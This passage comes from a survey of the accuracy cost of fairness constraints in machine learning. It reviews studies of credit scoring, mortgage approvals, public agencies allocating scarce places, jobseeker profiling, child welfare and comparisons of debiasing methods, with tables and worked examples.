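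These figures depend on a broad definition of default. At a score of 620, about 18% of people default on some account, but only about 2% would default on a new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it shows the differences between criteria more clearly. A lender concerned only with new loans would have different risks and a different break-even point, so its losses could be larger or smaller.

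### Eight methods on seven datasets

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, tested how well existing fairness methods work on repayment data. Their seven datasets contain between 1,000 and 307,511 people, and the protected group is applicants under 25. They measured profit per euro lent as

C × (approved repayers − refused repayers) − B × approved defaulters,

with each type of applicant expressed as a share of the total. C is the interest on a repaid loan, set at 0.2664. B is the share of the loan lost in a default. They assumed a 55% chance of losing nothing, a 10% chance of losing everything, and otherwise a loss spread evenly between the two, which makes the average 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.275.

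The table shows average changes relative to unconstrained models. The error-rate gap in the last column is the average of the differences between age groups in recall and in false positive rate.

| Method | AUC | Profit | Reduction in error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover (penalty in training) | +0.4% | −4.3% | 9% |
| Meta fair algorithm (constraint in training) | −3.0% | −7.3% | −21% |
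| Disparate impact remover (adjusts features) | +0.8% | −10.6% | 5% |
| Adversarial debiasing | −0.2% | −13.9% | 3% |
| Reweighing | −3.2% | −23.0% | 61% |
| Platt scaling (recalibrates each group) | −0.5% | −27.0% | −108% |
| Reject option (changes uncertain decisions) | −8.6% | −30.7% | 75% |
| Equalized odds processor | −16.2% | −59.7% | −11% |

AUC was a poor measure of the financial loss. Platt scaling barely changed the AUC but reduced profit by more than a quarter. With the disparate impact remover, the AUC rose but profit fell by a tenth. Across all the models, the rank correlation between AUC and profit was 0.80.

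Three of the methods lowered profit without improving fairness, because they widened the error gap. The clearest case is the equalized odds processor, which lost 60% of profit without bringing error rates closer together. It implements Hardt and colleagues' method, which kept 80% of maximum profit on the FICO scores. Among the methods that narrowed the gap, those that narrowed it most also lost the most profit.

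Kozodoi and colleagues then selected the best combinations of profit and fairness among all the models they had trained. Keeping the error gap below 20 percentage points reduced profit by an average of 4.9%, whereas eliminating the gap reduced it by more than 35%. They conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at relatively low cost. But the 20-point target is lenient, since the unconstrained models already met it on average in three of the seven datasets. The researchers also selected the best combinations using the test data, which favours models that happened to do well on that sample.

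All these percentages depend on the approval cutoff. Under the profit formula, a lender should approve anyone with more than about a one-in-three chance of repaying. The models approved only 55% to 62% of people in each dataset, even though over 90% repaid in three of them. The reported losses therefore apply to a lender that turns away many profitable customers, and a lender with a lower cutoff could lose a different share of its profit.

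### Mortgage approvals as the label

Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2023), in *AI and Housing Discrimination*, studied 2.9 million US mortgage applications from 2019, which lenders must disclose by law. The records include the lender's decision but not whether the borrower repaid. They trained a standard model to predict approval and a second model with a statistical parity constraint, and compared the two on a fifth of the applications.

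| | Black applicants, standard model | Black applicants, parity model | Others, standard model | Others, parity model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 10.7% | 28.4% | 28.1% | 29.8% |
| Accuracy | 92.6% | 77.9% | 86.8% | 84.9% |

In Zou and Khern-am-nuai's study, a fairness constraint reduced the gap in approval rates from 17.40 to 1.46 percentage points. Overall accuracy fell by about 3 points, from 87.2% to 84.4%, and accuracy for Black applicants fell by almost 15 points. False positives rose by 362%, from 4,551 to 21,039. Zou and Khern-am-nuai conclude that fairness imposes a substantial cost on the lender.

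"Accuracy" here means agreement with lenders' past decisions. A model with perfect accuracy would reproduce those decisions, including any discrimination in them. A false positive is an application that the model approves and the lender declined, and nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid. The 362% increase therefore does not measure losses from default. It is also an increase from a low base, from 1.3% to 5.9% of the applications that lenders had declined.

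The lenders had approved 17.9% of Black applicants and 39.7% of others in the test data, so no model could both match their decisions and equalize approval rates. The parity model approved 12,494 Black applicants, while the lenders had approved 7,895, so at least 4,599 of the model's approvals were false positives.

But much of the fall in accuracy came from the method rather than the constraint itself. The published approval and accuracy rates imply that false positives rose from about 45 to 7,200 among Black applicants and from about 4,500 to 13,900 among others, so more than half of the increase was among people the constraint was not meant to help. The parity model approved 9,068 more of these other applicants than the standard model, but about 300 fewer of those whom lenders had approved. If it had changed only the decisions about Black applicants, overall accuracy would have fallen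 by about 1.1 points instead of 2.8, though a lawful model might not be able to treat the groups separately in this way.

Zou and Khern-am-nuai also report that the average approved loan to Black applicants fell from $258,250 to $163,820, and count this as a harm. But the model does not set loan sizes. The average fell because the additional people it approved had applied for smaller loans. Multiplying the average by the number of approvals shows that total lending to Black applicants would have risen by 68%.

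The label's "declined" category may also include applications that ended in some other way, such as those that applicants withdrew. It contains 62% of applications, whereas *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) reports a denial rate of 6.5% for 2.1 million conventional home-purchase applications from 2018. The two samples cover different kinds of loan, but that may not explain so large a difference.

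Cofone and Khern-am-nuai later argued that the additional false positives should worry lenders less if the outcome variable is racially skewed. They describe this variable as similarity to people who repaid past loans, but the model predicted approval. Their argument is stronger for an approval label, because a prejudiced refusal enters the data directly as a correct answer. Even so, the data contain no evidence that the additional borrowers would have repaid, so they cannot show whether parity would have raised or lowered the lenders' profits.

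### Repayment known only for approved borrowers

Using repayment as the label avoids this problem but does not solve the selective labels problem. A fairness constraint usually requires a lender to approve some people it would otherwise refuse, and the data don't show whether those people would have repaid. Researchers can either re-sort people who already had loans or assume, as the New York bail study did for jailed defendants, that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with similar records.

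That assumption fails if loan officers acted on information missing from the data. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records. After interviewing them, an officer approves 60, of whom 54 repay. Only 30 of the 40 refused applicants would have repaid. A model trained on the approved loans gives all 100 a 90% chance of repaying, although the true figure for those refused is 75%. If the lender earns €10 on each repaid loan and loses €50 on each default, the model predicts a profit of €160 from lending to the 40, but the lender would actually lose €200. A researcher relying on this model would underestimate the cost of a constraint that led the lender to approve these people.

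Prejudice can produce the opposite error. If loan officers held one group to a higher standard, the applicants they refused from that group may be better risks than those they barely approved from other groups. The model may then overestimate the cost of approving more of that group, or fail to predict a profit from doing so.

Caro and Nelson (2024), in *The Arity of Disparity*, suggest three ways to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. Researchers can check how these applicants repaid other kinds of loan, or how they repaid loans from competing lenders. Regulators could also have lenders approve some applicants by lottery as part of a compliance examination. The lottery gives the most direct evidence, because it creates outcomes for people the lender would have refused, but it requires the lender to accept some expected losses. The FICO study resembles the first approach,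 since its label covers every account a person held, but it leaves out people who had no account on which to default.

### When credit files say less about some groups

Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, point out that credit reports contain less data on racial and ethnic minorities, in part because these groups have had less access to credit. They use "differential validity" to mean that a screening measure, such as a credit score, predicts the later outcome better for one group than for another. According to Caro and Nelson's summary of Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), credit scores are closer to random guesses for minority applicants than for majority applicants, mainly because minority applicants have shorter or less detailed credit histories.

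A lender can equalize approval rates without correcting this difference. Caro and Nelson describe an imaginary scoring machine that lacks data on many members of one group and approves them by a weighted coin flip. Approval rates are equal, but whether a member of that group gets a loan has little to do with ability to repay. The coin flip does not achieve the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act's aim of making credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers".

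An invented example shows how the two goals can diverge. Groups A and B have 100 applicants each, of whom 80 and 76 would repay. From group A's files, the lender can identify 75 people with a 96% chance of repaying. Group B's files contain so little information that the lender estimates the same 76% chance for everyone. The lender earns €10 on a repaid loan and loses €50 on a default, so it expects a profit only when the chance of repayment is above 83%. Later it obtains better data and can identify 60 people in group B with a 95% chance of repaying.

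| Data on group B | Rule | Loans to A | Loans to B | Defaults in B | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin files | No constraint | 75 | 0 | 0 | €570 |
| Thin files | Equal approval rates | 75 | 75 | 18 | €240 |
| Better data | No constraint | 75 | 60 | 3 | €990 |
| Better data | Equal approval rates | 60 | 60 | 3 | €876 |

With thin files, a lender that equalizes approval rates lends to 57 people in group B who repay and 18 who default. With the better data, it can lend to the same number of people who repay, with 15 fewer defaults. But if it then drops the constraint, the gap in approval rates grows from zero to 15 points. A regulator who looked only at approval rates would see this as a step backwards, although just as many creditworthy people in group B get loans and fewer people default.

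The thin files also make the constraint more expensive. The constraint reduces profit by 58% when the lender has to choose group B's borrowers at random, and by 12% when the lender can tell them apart. The 12% loss comes entirely from refusing 15 good borrowers in group A.

Caro and colleagues propose that regulators weigh equal approval rates against equal validity instead of considering approval rates alone. Caro and Nelson would apply the same balance to the legal search for less discriminatory alternatives by limiting both kinds of disparity. Neither proposal settles how much weight each goal should have. Default can harm a borrower's finances for years, which is a reason to favour accuracy. But people in a group that lenders have long excluded may be unable to build the credit histories that would make their scores accurate unless lenders approve more of them.

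### Designs that produce small and large losses

Kozodoi and colleagues' results for individual datasets suggest that the default rate has a large effect on the loss. The table shows their results with the reject option, the method that narrowed the error gap most.

| Dataset | Default rate | Share under 25 | Error gap, before and after (points) | Change in AUC (points) | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
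| UK lender | 4% | 20% | 21 → 2 | −6 | +1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 7% | 2% | 14 → 5 | −8 | −4% |
| Home Credit | 8% | 4% | 24 → 2 | −6 | −5% |
| Taiwan | 23% | 14% | 9 → 3 | −5 | −20% |
| PAKDD contest | 26% | 11% | 41 → 6 | −4 | −42% |
| Germany | 30% | 19% | 20 → 9 | −10 | −48% |
| Benelux lender | 33% | 12% | 27 → 7 | −8 | −24% |

In the three datasets with default rates of 8% or less, profit changed by no more than 5%, even though the AUC fell by 6 to 8 points. In the other four, profit fell by 20% to 48%. The swap formula from the theory of fairness constraints may explain this difference. The approval rate hardly changed, so the constraint mainly replaced some borrowers with others. When almost everyone repays, the borrowers removed and those added have nearly the same risk. Small protected groups may also have limited the change in profit in two of the low-default datasets, but not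 in the UK data, where a fifth of the people were under 25.

Seven datasets are too few to establish this pattern firmly, and it depends on Kozodoi and colleagues' assumption that the interest rate and loss on default are the same for all of them. Lenders with safer customers usually charge lower interest, so each default cancels the earnings from more good loans, and real losses in low-default markets could be larger than the table suggests.

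The loss also depends on how strict the constraint is. The average loss was only 4.9% with a target that left an error gap of up to 20 points, while equalizing rates completely in the FICO study led to losses of 19% and 30%. The choice of criterion made much more difference with the FICO scores than in the earlier hypothetical programme with 300 places, because both the scores' accuracy and the default rates differed between groups.

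Studies that report only the AUC tend to find small losses. The most recent example with repayment outcomes is *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026), which uses 20,000 records from a digital lender in Southern Europe. Reweighing raised the disadvantaged group's approval rate from 67% to 85% of the other group's, while the AUC of a logistic regression fell from 0.734 to 0.723. The paper concludes that the trade-off is weaker than people assume. However, it does not report profit, and an AUC loss of this size could be trivial or serious for a lender.

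Some of the paper's other figures are also hard to reconcile. The model's predictions have an average squared error of 0.162, but assigning every borrower the average default risk of 15.2% would produce a smaller error, 0.129. The reported gap and ratio between approval rates imply that the model approved only about 12% of one group and 17% of the other, although 85% of borrowers repaid. These inconsistencies make the paper weak evidence about the size of the loss.

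Its results do show how much the baseline matters. A more complex model with a fairness method reached an AUC of 0.765 and an approval ratio of 0.84. It was fairer than the ordinary logistic regression and its AUC was 3.1 points higher, but its AUC was 2.7 points lower than that of the best unconstrained model, a neural network with an AUC of 0.792. Similarly, on the Taiwanese data in Kozodoi and colleagues' experiment, the prejudice remover earned 37% more than the average unconstrained model and had an AUC 3 points higher. The prejudice remover's fairness penalty cannot have added information about borrowers, so the gain must come from the weakness of the baseline, an average of four types of model. A lender that already used the best of the four might have gained nothing.

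## Studies with public agencies that allocate scarce help

A lender can approve every applicant it expects to profit from, but a public programme usually has a fixed number of places and more people in need than it can serve. Making such a programme fairer means moving places from one group to another. The loss of accuracy is the resulting fall in precision at top k, the share of the k places that go to people who have the predicted outcome. Rodolfa and colleagues measured this loss in four settings and found almost none. Later research suggests that the number of places, the fairness criterion and the base rate all affect whether other programmes can expect the same result.

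### Four programmes

Three of the settings came from the researchers' own projects with government agencies. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health care to people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose, California, has too few inspectors to visit all of its roughly 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year. El Salvador's Ministry of Education runs programmes to keep students in school but cannot afford them for everyone.

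The fourth setting uses public data from DonorsChoose, a charity whose website lets teachers ask for donations to classroom projects. The researchers imagined a programme to advise teachers whose projects seemed unlikely to reach their funding goal.

| Setting | Outcome to predict | Base rate | Places (k) | Groups compared | Test cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County | Jail booking within 12 months | 12% | 500 people | White and non-white people | 10 |
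| San Jose | Serious safety violation within a year | 43% | 500 properties | Neighbourhoods with median incomes above and below $55,000 | 9 |
| El Salvador | Not returning to school the next year | 25% | 10,000 students | Students who are old for their grade and others | 5 |
| DonorsChoose | Not fully funded within four months | 24% | 1,000 projects | Schools with more and fewer poor pupils | 10 |

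The researchers trained many versions of several types of model, including random forests and logistic regressions, and chose among them by precision at top k. The selected models' precision was about twice the base rate in three settings and more than four times in Johnson County. These models were therefore a reasonably strong baseline. In some of the credit studies, by contrast, a fairness method appeared to raise profit because the models it replaced were weak.

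### How the method divides the places

The fairness criterion was equal recall. To meet it, the method decides how many places each group receives and gives them to the group's highest-scoring members. It works as follows:

1. Take an earlier cohort whose outcomes are known. Rank the members of each group by risk score, breaking ties at random.
2. Go down each group's list and write next to each person the share of the group's true cases found so far. This would be the group's recall if selection stopped at that person.
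3. Merge the lists in order of these recall figures, starting with the lowest. Where two people have the same figure, put the one with the higher position in their own group first.
4. Take the first k people on the merged list and count how many belong to each group.
5. In the new cohort, give each group that number of places and fill them with its highest-scoring members.

Suppose a programme has four places. Group A has four true cases, one of which ranks too low on the group's list to appear in the table, and group B has two.

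| Position in own group | True case in A? | Recall in A so far | True case in B? | Recall in B so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 25% | No | 0% |
| 2 | Yes | 50% | Yes | 50% |
| 3 | No | 50% | No | 50% |
| 4 | Yes | 75% | Yes | 100% |

The merged list begins with B's first person, A's first person and the second person from each group. Each group therefore gets two places, and recall is 50% in both. If these four members of A all scored higher than anyone in B, a single ranking would give A all four places, and recall would be 75% in A and 0% in B. Three of the four selections are correct under either rule, so equalizing recall does not reduce precision here.

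A group's recall never falls as it receives more places, so apart from ties, only one division of k places equalizes recall. Any method that equalizes recall and preserves the ranking within each group therefore produces the same division.

An agency doesn't know the new cohort's outcomes when it selects people, so the researchers tested the method on three successive cohorts. They trained models on the first and used the second to choose a model and divide the places. They then retrained that model on the second cohort, applied it to the third with the same division of places, and measured precision and recall. They repeated the test with all three cohorts moved forward in time. The test shows whether a division that equalized recall in the past still comes close to equalizing it after conditions change.

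### Changes in precision and recall

The first experiment used a single test period in Johnson County and compared every model before and after the adjustment. All the unadjusted models had large disparities, so the county could not have avoided them by choosing a different model. The adjustment changed precision by an average of −0.0006, with a standard deviation of 0.0087 across models. With 500 places, that is an average loss of 0.3 correct selections, and most models gained or lost no more than about four.

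The full study covered all four settings. Without an adjustment, recall in Johnson County was 50% higher for white people than for non-white people, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities in every setting and changed precision by no more than one percentage point. None of the differences in precision was close to statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.83 for DonorsChoose, 0.47 for San Jose, 0.84 for Johnson County and 0.71 for El Salvador).

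Even one percentage point can matter in a large programme, since it amounts to five people in Johnson County but 100 students in El Salvador. For comparison, the San Jose model had 30% higher precision than the city's existing system for prioritizing inspections. An agency that replaced such a system with an adjusted model would keep nearly all of this improvement.

The researchers also tried a composite model, which uses whichever model works best for each group. It was no more precise than a single adjusted model, and it was worse at equalizing recall for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each cohort in Johnson County. They suspect overfitting. The model that looks best on a small group may look precise partly by luck, and the method then gives that group too few places. For example, if a group needs 30 correct selections and its model seems to have a precision of 60%, the method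 gives it 50 places. If precision in the next cohort is only 45%, just 22 or 23 of those 50 selections are correct.

To test this explanation, the researchers resampled the data so that Hispanic people made up between 5% and 38% of the population. The composite model did poorly when their share was small but did about as well as the single model when it was above 20%. The researchers also varied the number of places in Johnson County. Precision was almost the same with and without the adjustment at every number they tried, and the single model consistently reduced the disparities.

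### What the significance tests can establish

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two quantities are equal, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Suppose the change in precision varies between cohorts with a standard deviation of two percentage points. An average loss would have to be at least about 2.5 points to be significant with five cohorts, as in El Salvador, and about 1.4 points with ten.

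The cohorts also overlap, so ten of them contain less information than ten independent cohorts would. San Jose's models ranked largely the same properties each time, and people in Johnson County remained eligible for three years after leaving jail.

The small size of the measured changes is better evidence than the p-values. To rule out a meaningful loss, a researcher would decide how large a loss matters, perhaps one percentage point, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that limit. An estimate below one point is not enough on its own.

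The researchers describe their results as practical counterexamples to the common assumption that fairness requires a large sacrifice of accuracy. Four settings are enough to support that claim, but not to establish how much accuracy is usually lost. Ghani spoke more broadly in a university news article, *Machine Learning Can Be Fair and Accurate* (Aupperlee, 2021), saying, "You don't have to sacrifice accuracy to build systems that are fair and equitable." The study supports this for equal recall in programmes that offer help or protection. It did not test whether equalizing recall by race widens disparities by sex. It also did not test equal false positive rates, which matter more when selection leads to jail or the loss of a loan.

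### Social services in Los Angeles

The recall-balancing method came from an earlier project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020) describe in *Case Study*. The office wanted to offer social services instead of ordinary prosecution to people who repeatedly faced misdemeanour charges. Each person's plan takes time to prepare, so the office needed to know who was likely to return. The model predicted which of 415,614 people with more than one earlier case or jail booking would have another within six months. The researchers assumed that staff could prepare 150 plans.

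In the first half of 2017, 109 of the 150 highest-ranked people returned, a precision of 72.7%, compared with a base rate of 4.4%. But Hispanic people had lower recall than Black or white people. The researchers gave the office two ways to correct this:

| Option | Equal recall | Recall in proportion to each group's base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 150 places and move some between groups | Precision falls to 70.7% | Precision falls to 70.7% |
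| Keep the 150 people and add others | 218 places | 228 places |

With 150 places, adjusting the model for fairness reduces the number of correct selections from 109 to 106. This drop is smaller than the ordinary variation between periods. In the second half of 2017, only 104 of the unadjusted model's 150 highest-ranked people returned.

Expanding the programme avoids taking a place from anyone, but staff must prepare 45% to 52% more plans. The increase is this large because no group's recall falls, so recall for the under-represented groups has to rise all the way to the target instead of meeting the others partway. Whether fairness requires many more plans therefore depends on whether the office is willing to withdraw help from some people it would otherwise have selected.

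The choice of recall target also affects who gets help. With 150 places, equal recall gives Black people fewer places than the unadjusted ranking does. Recall in proportion to base rates gives them about as many as the unadjusted ranking, because a larger share of Black people return to the justice system. Rodolfa and colleagues included the proportional target because equal recall would at best help every group in proportion to its need, without narrowing existing differences between groups' return rates.

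The 109 correct selections were only 0.6% of the 18,374 people who returned. When a programme reaches so few of the people in need, reassigning a few places can eliminate a large relative disparity between groups, but more than 98% of the people in need in every group still get no plan.

The programme's design makes several common problems less serious. Staff use a plan only if the person returns, so a false positive wastes staff time but does little harm to the person. The office also wanted to predict new cases and bookings, not underlying crime, so the label matches its purpose even if police arrest some groups more readily. And because the plan takes effect only after the person returns, the office can keep measuring recall. Recall is harder to measure in a job-training programme, since nobody knows which trainees who found work would have found it anyway.

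### Why the number of places matters

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani suggest that the losses were small because the programmes had few places. An agency that selects only the highest-risk people may find many true cases on both sides of the cutoff, so it can replace people just above the cutoff with people just below it and lose little precision. By the swap formula, if a programme with 500 places reassigns 50 of them and loses one percentage point of precision, the people removed had an average risk only ten percentage points higher than the people added.

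They expected larger losses in programmes with more places, because true cases become sparser further down the ranking, so an agency has to swap more people to change recall by the same amount. They also expected larger losses where a model predicts much less accurately for one group. Their tests in Johnson County did not show a greater loss at larger programme sizes, but the tests covered only one population.

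Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, studied the question more systematically. They kept the number of selections fixed, so that a change in accuracy could come only from selecting different people. Let r be the share of the population selected, b the base rate and p the share of the population that loses a place to someone else. Each swap loses at most one correct selection, so

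loss of recall ≤ p/b and loss of precision ≤ p/r.

The share that loses a place, p, cannot exceed r, because only selected people have places to lose. It also cannot exceed 1 − r, because the people who gain places must come from those not selected. Having few places limits the loss of recall but not the loss of precision. Suppose the base rate is 20% and a programme selects 1% of the population. Recall is then at most 5%, so equalizing any measure can reduce it by at most five percentage points, but precision could in principle fall from 100% to zero. If the programme selects 90%, precision can fall by at most 0.1/0.9, or 11 points.

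Goethals and colleagues then measured the loss of precision at every selection rate from 1% to 100% on six standard datasets.

| Dataset and outcome | Base rate | Average loss, statistical parity (points) | Average loss, equal opportunity (points) | Selection rates with the highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census, high income | 24% | 2.5 | 0.9 | Low |
| COMPAS, low risk | 52% | 2.6 | 1.4 | Low |
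| Dutch census, high-level job | 48% | 2.8 | 0.7 | Medium |
| Law students, passing the bar exam | 89% | 0.5 | 0.3 | High |
| Celebrity photos, wearing earrings | 21% | 6.9 | 0.9 | Low |
| Skin images, cancer | 14% | 0.1 | 0.0 | Low |

The average loss from equal opportunity was at most 1.4 points, broadly consistent with the results from the four public programmes. However, these averages include selection rates near 100%, where almost no one is left unselected to swap in. In four of the six datasets, the loss was highest at low selection rates, the opposite of what Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani expected.

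Goethals and colleagues reconcile the findings by showing that, in their data, the loss was negligible at very low selection rates only when the base rate was much higher than the selection rate and the model was accurate enough. The public programmes seem to have met both conditions. El Salvador's programme would select about 3% of students when 25% drop out, and San Jose would inspect 11% of properties when 43% have serious violations. Each group then contains many more true cases than the programme can serve, and a good model can put enough of them near the top of the group's list.

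Goethals and colleagues also changed one feature of the US census data at a time. The loss in accuracy shrank when they reduced the difference in base rates, made the disadvantaged group smaller or added random noise to everyone's features. It grew when they added noise only to the disadvantaged group's features, especially under equal opportunity. These results support the other part of Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani's explanation. They also show that a small loss can mean that the model predicts badly for everyone and so has less accuracy to lose.

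A designer also has to enforce fairness at the number of places the agency has. When Goethals and colleagues applied three popular fairness methods and then varied the share of people selected, the gap between the groups' selection rates fluctuated widely. In Johnson County, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani tested a method that constrains recall during training. When they selected the model's 500 highest-scoring people, recall was no more equal across groups than with an unconstrained model.

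Two papers from 2026 show that a limited number of places does not guarantee a small loss. In the experiments in *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026), an agency could select at most 25% of people. This limit often determined the best threshold almost by itself, so the weight placed on fairness had little effect. Simple rules designed only for fairness stayed within the limit but performed far worse. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves that, for some fairness definitions, there is no upper bound on how much better an unconstrained allocation can be than a fair one. The loss is bounded under a modified version of equal opportunity. These are worst-case results, so they are compatible with the small losses in the four programmes.

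### Predicting long-term unemployment

Employment offices in several countries use risk scores to decide which jobseekers need extra support, and studies of these scores report larger trade-offs. Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, examined a model from the Flemish employment service in Belgium. Among jobseekers who later found work, those of foreign origin were 2.6 times as likely as others to have been wrongly rated high-risk when the model was at its most accurate setting. This figure does not measure how much accuracy the service would lose by removing the disparity.

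The harm from such a rating depends on how the office uses it. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) reports that the Flemish service has used its scores to contact people at high risk first. A mistaken high-risk rating there brings earlier help. Under a plan from the Austrian service, by contrast, people with poor prospects would get only limited support, so the same mistake could deprive someone of training.

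A Swiss study appears to show a much larger loss than those found in the four programmes. Räz (2025), in *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, used administrative records of jobseekers from 2014 to 2019, about 20% of whom received benefits in each of their first 12 months of unemployment. He set a threshold that identified 80% of these long-term cases. Older jobseekers had more false positives, so he set separate thresholds for three age groups to equalize false positive rates. Recall fell from 80% to 66%, but overall accuracy rose from its original 63%.

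But Räz did not keep the number of selections fixed. With a base rate of 20%, a recall of 80% and an accuracy of 63%, the original rule must have flagged about 49% of jobseekers. Since accuracy rose while recall fell to 66%, the adjusted rule can have flagged at most about 43%. Part of the fall in recall therefore comes from selecting fewer people, which would lower recall even without a fairness constraint. The same figures imply that precision was about 33% before the adjustment and that it fell by no more than about two points and may have risen. Räz calls this part of his work preliminary and says that the adjusted rule is less efficient because it misses a third of long-term cases.

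Zezulka and Genin simulated who would remain unemployed after the office assigned people to programmes. They used records of about 100,000 Swiss jobseekers from 2003, of whom 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed. Requiring the risk predictions to satisfy statistical parity and equal opportunity made the programmes less effective at reducing long-term unemployment and at closing the gap between women and men.

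Statistical parity can have this effect because women were at higher risk. An office that helps the people at highest risk would probably give women more than a proportional share of places, and equal selection rates would take some of those places away. In the Los Angeles results, equal recall similarly reduced the number of places for Black people. In Zezulka and Genin's simulations, predicting how much each person would benefit from a programme worked better than predicting risk, for both overall unemployment and equality. The simulations depend on estimates of how each programme would have affected people who did not take part, so a field trial could produce different results.

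*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) notes that there is still little research on fairness in assigning unemployed people to programmes. Other researchers ask whether agencies should treat the number of places as fixed. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses records of 274,515 German jobseekers to study how far an office would have to expand its screening to reach most of those at high risk, given the errors in its predictions. Los Angeles likewise considered offering 218 places instead of 150.

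### Child welfare and homelessness

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses two risk models for families, and the models need different fairness criteria. According to *AI Mismatches* (2025), the Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect, whereas Hello Baby identifies families who may want early support. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that county guidelines strongly encourage workers to investigate the highest-scoring cases.

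A false positive from Hello Baby may lead to an unnecessary offer of help, whereas one from the screening tool may lead to an investigation and, at worst, the unjust separation of a family. A false negative from the screening tool may leave a child in danger. The evidence on equal recall from Johnson County and El Salvador is therefore relevant to Hello Baby, but is of little use for estimating how much accuracy would be lost by equalizing false positives in hotline decisions. The screening tool predicts placement in foster care within two years, which depends on officials' decisions as well as on danger to the child, so a measured loss of accuracy could partly reflect label bias.

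In services for homeless people, fair access does not guarantee fair results. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) reports that Los Angeles allocated housing at equal rates across racial groups, but Black residents of permanent supportive housing returned to homelessness more often than others. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) uses records from a regional homelessness system to study cases where groups benefit differently from the same service. In these cases, when places are limited, an allocation that is fair by one measure of benefit can be unfair by another. Equalizing recall would not resolve this conflict, because recall measures who receives a place, not how much it helps them.

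## Experiments that compare many models, methods and datasets

The studies of courts, lenders and public programmes differ in their data, models and fairness criteria, so it is hard to tell why one found a large loss of accuracy and another a small one. Other researchers apply one fairness method to many datasets, or many methods to the same dataset. In their experiments, the measured loss often depends as much on how analysts enforce a fairness criterion as on which criterion they choose. Some researchers search among models of nearly equal accuracy for one with a smaller disparity, hoping to avoid any loss.

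### One method in eight evaluations

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested one method in eight evaluations, in areas including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The method gives each group its own threshold, chosen to meet either statistical parity or equalized odds. Two of the evaluations use the same records of 18,692 law students, so the results come from seven independent sources. Narla measured the change in accuracy in five of the eight evaluations.

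The models differed most on the law students' records. They predicted who would pass the bar exam, under a constraint that required equal predicted pass rates for two racial groups. One model, logistic regression, adds up weighted features, while the other two combine many decision trees.

| Model | Gap in predicted pass rates, before and after (points) | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
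| Gradient boosting | 34.2 → 1.4 | 15.9 |
| Logistic regression | 32.9 → 1.0 | 14.8 |
| Random forest | 33.6 → 1.2 | 1.0 |

On COMPAS and on Folktables, a census dataset used here to predict income, accuracy fell by 3.5 points or less. But the constraint also removed less of the disparity in those datasets. In the COMPAS test data, it still left a gap in selection rates of 16 to 20 points among racial groups with at least 30 people.

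Much of the accuracy loss among law students may come from a change in how thresholds were chosen rather than from fairness. Before the constraint, each model predicted the outcome with the higher estimated probability, which maximises overall accuracy. With the constraint, Narla chose thresholds that maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the share of passes and the share of failures predicted correctly. These two objectives lead to very different thresholds when one outcome is rare.

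Suppose 900 of 1,000 students pass. A model rates 700 students as strong, of whom 680 pass, and 300 as weak, of whom 220 pass. Predicting that everyone will pass is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. Predicting that only the strong students will pass raises balanced accuracy to 78% and lowers overall accuracy to 76%. Switching the objective from overall to balanced accuracy thus lowers overall accuracy by 14 percentage points, even without a fairness constraint.

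Narla acknowledges this problem and did not test unconstrained models with the new objective, so the reported losses combine both effects. In data from Lending Club, a consumer lender, for example, gradient boosting at first predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The constraint made the rates almost equal by raising them from less than 4% to about 40% in every quarter, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted.

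Narla presents the random forest's one-point loss of accuracy as a counterexample to the idea that a large gain in fairness always requires a large loss of accuracy. The change of objective may explain this result too. Narla set the thresholds on the same records used to train the models, which a random forest fits almost perfectly. When a model separates passes from failures that well, the same predictions maximise both kinds of accuracy, so the new objective probably changed little.

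The constraint did not always reduce the disparity. It narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5. Most of the failures among the 14 cases came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data contain seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, so one person can determine it. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, the constraint narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. In the remaining case, a random forest trained on the records of 395 school students, the gap widened from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When Narla set the thresholds on records not used to train the forest, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

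### Group-specific thresholds against other methods

In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) compared several methods on the data from the four-programme study. They kept the same numbers of places and again aimed for equal recall.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove group membership from the data | Smaller disparities in two settings, no change in one, slightly larger in one |
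| Resample the training data | Some versions helped in two settings, none achieved equal recall in the other two |
| Constrain error rates during training | Slightly smaller disparities in three settings, much larger in one |
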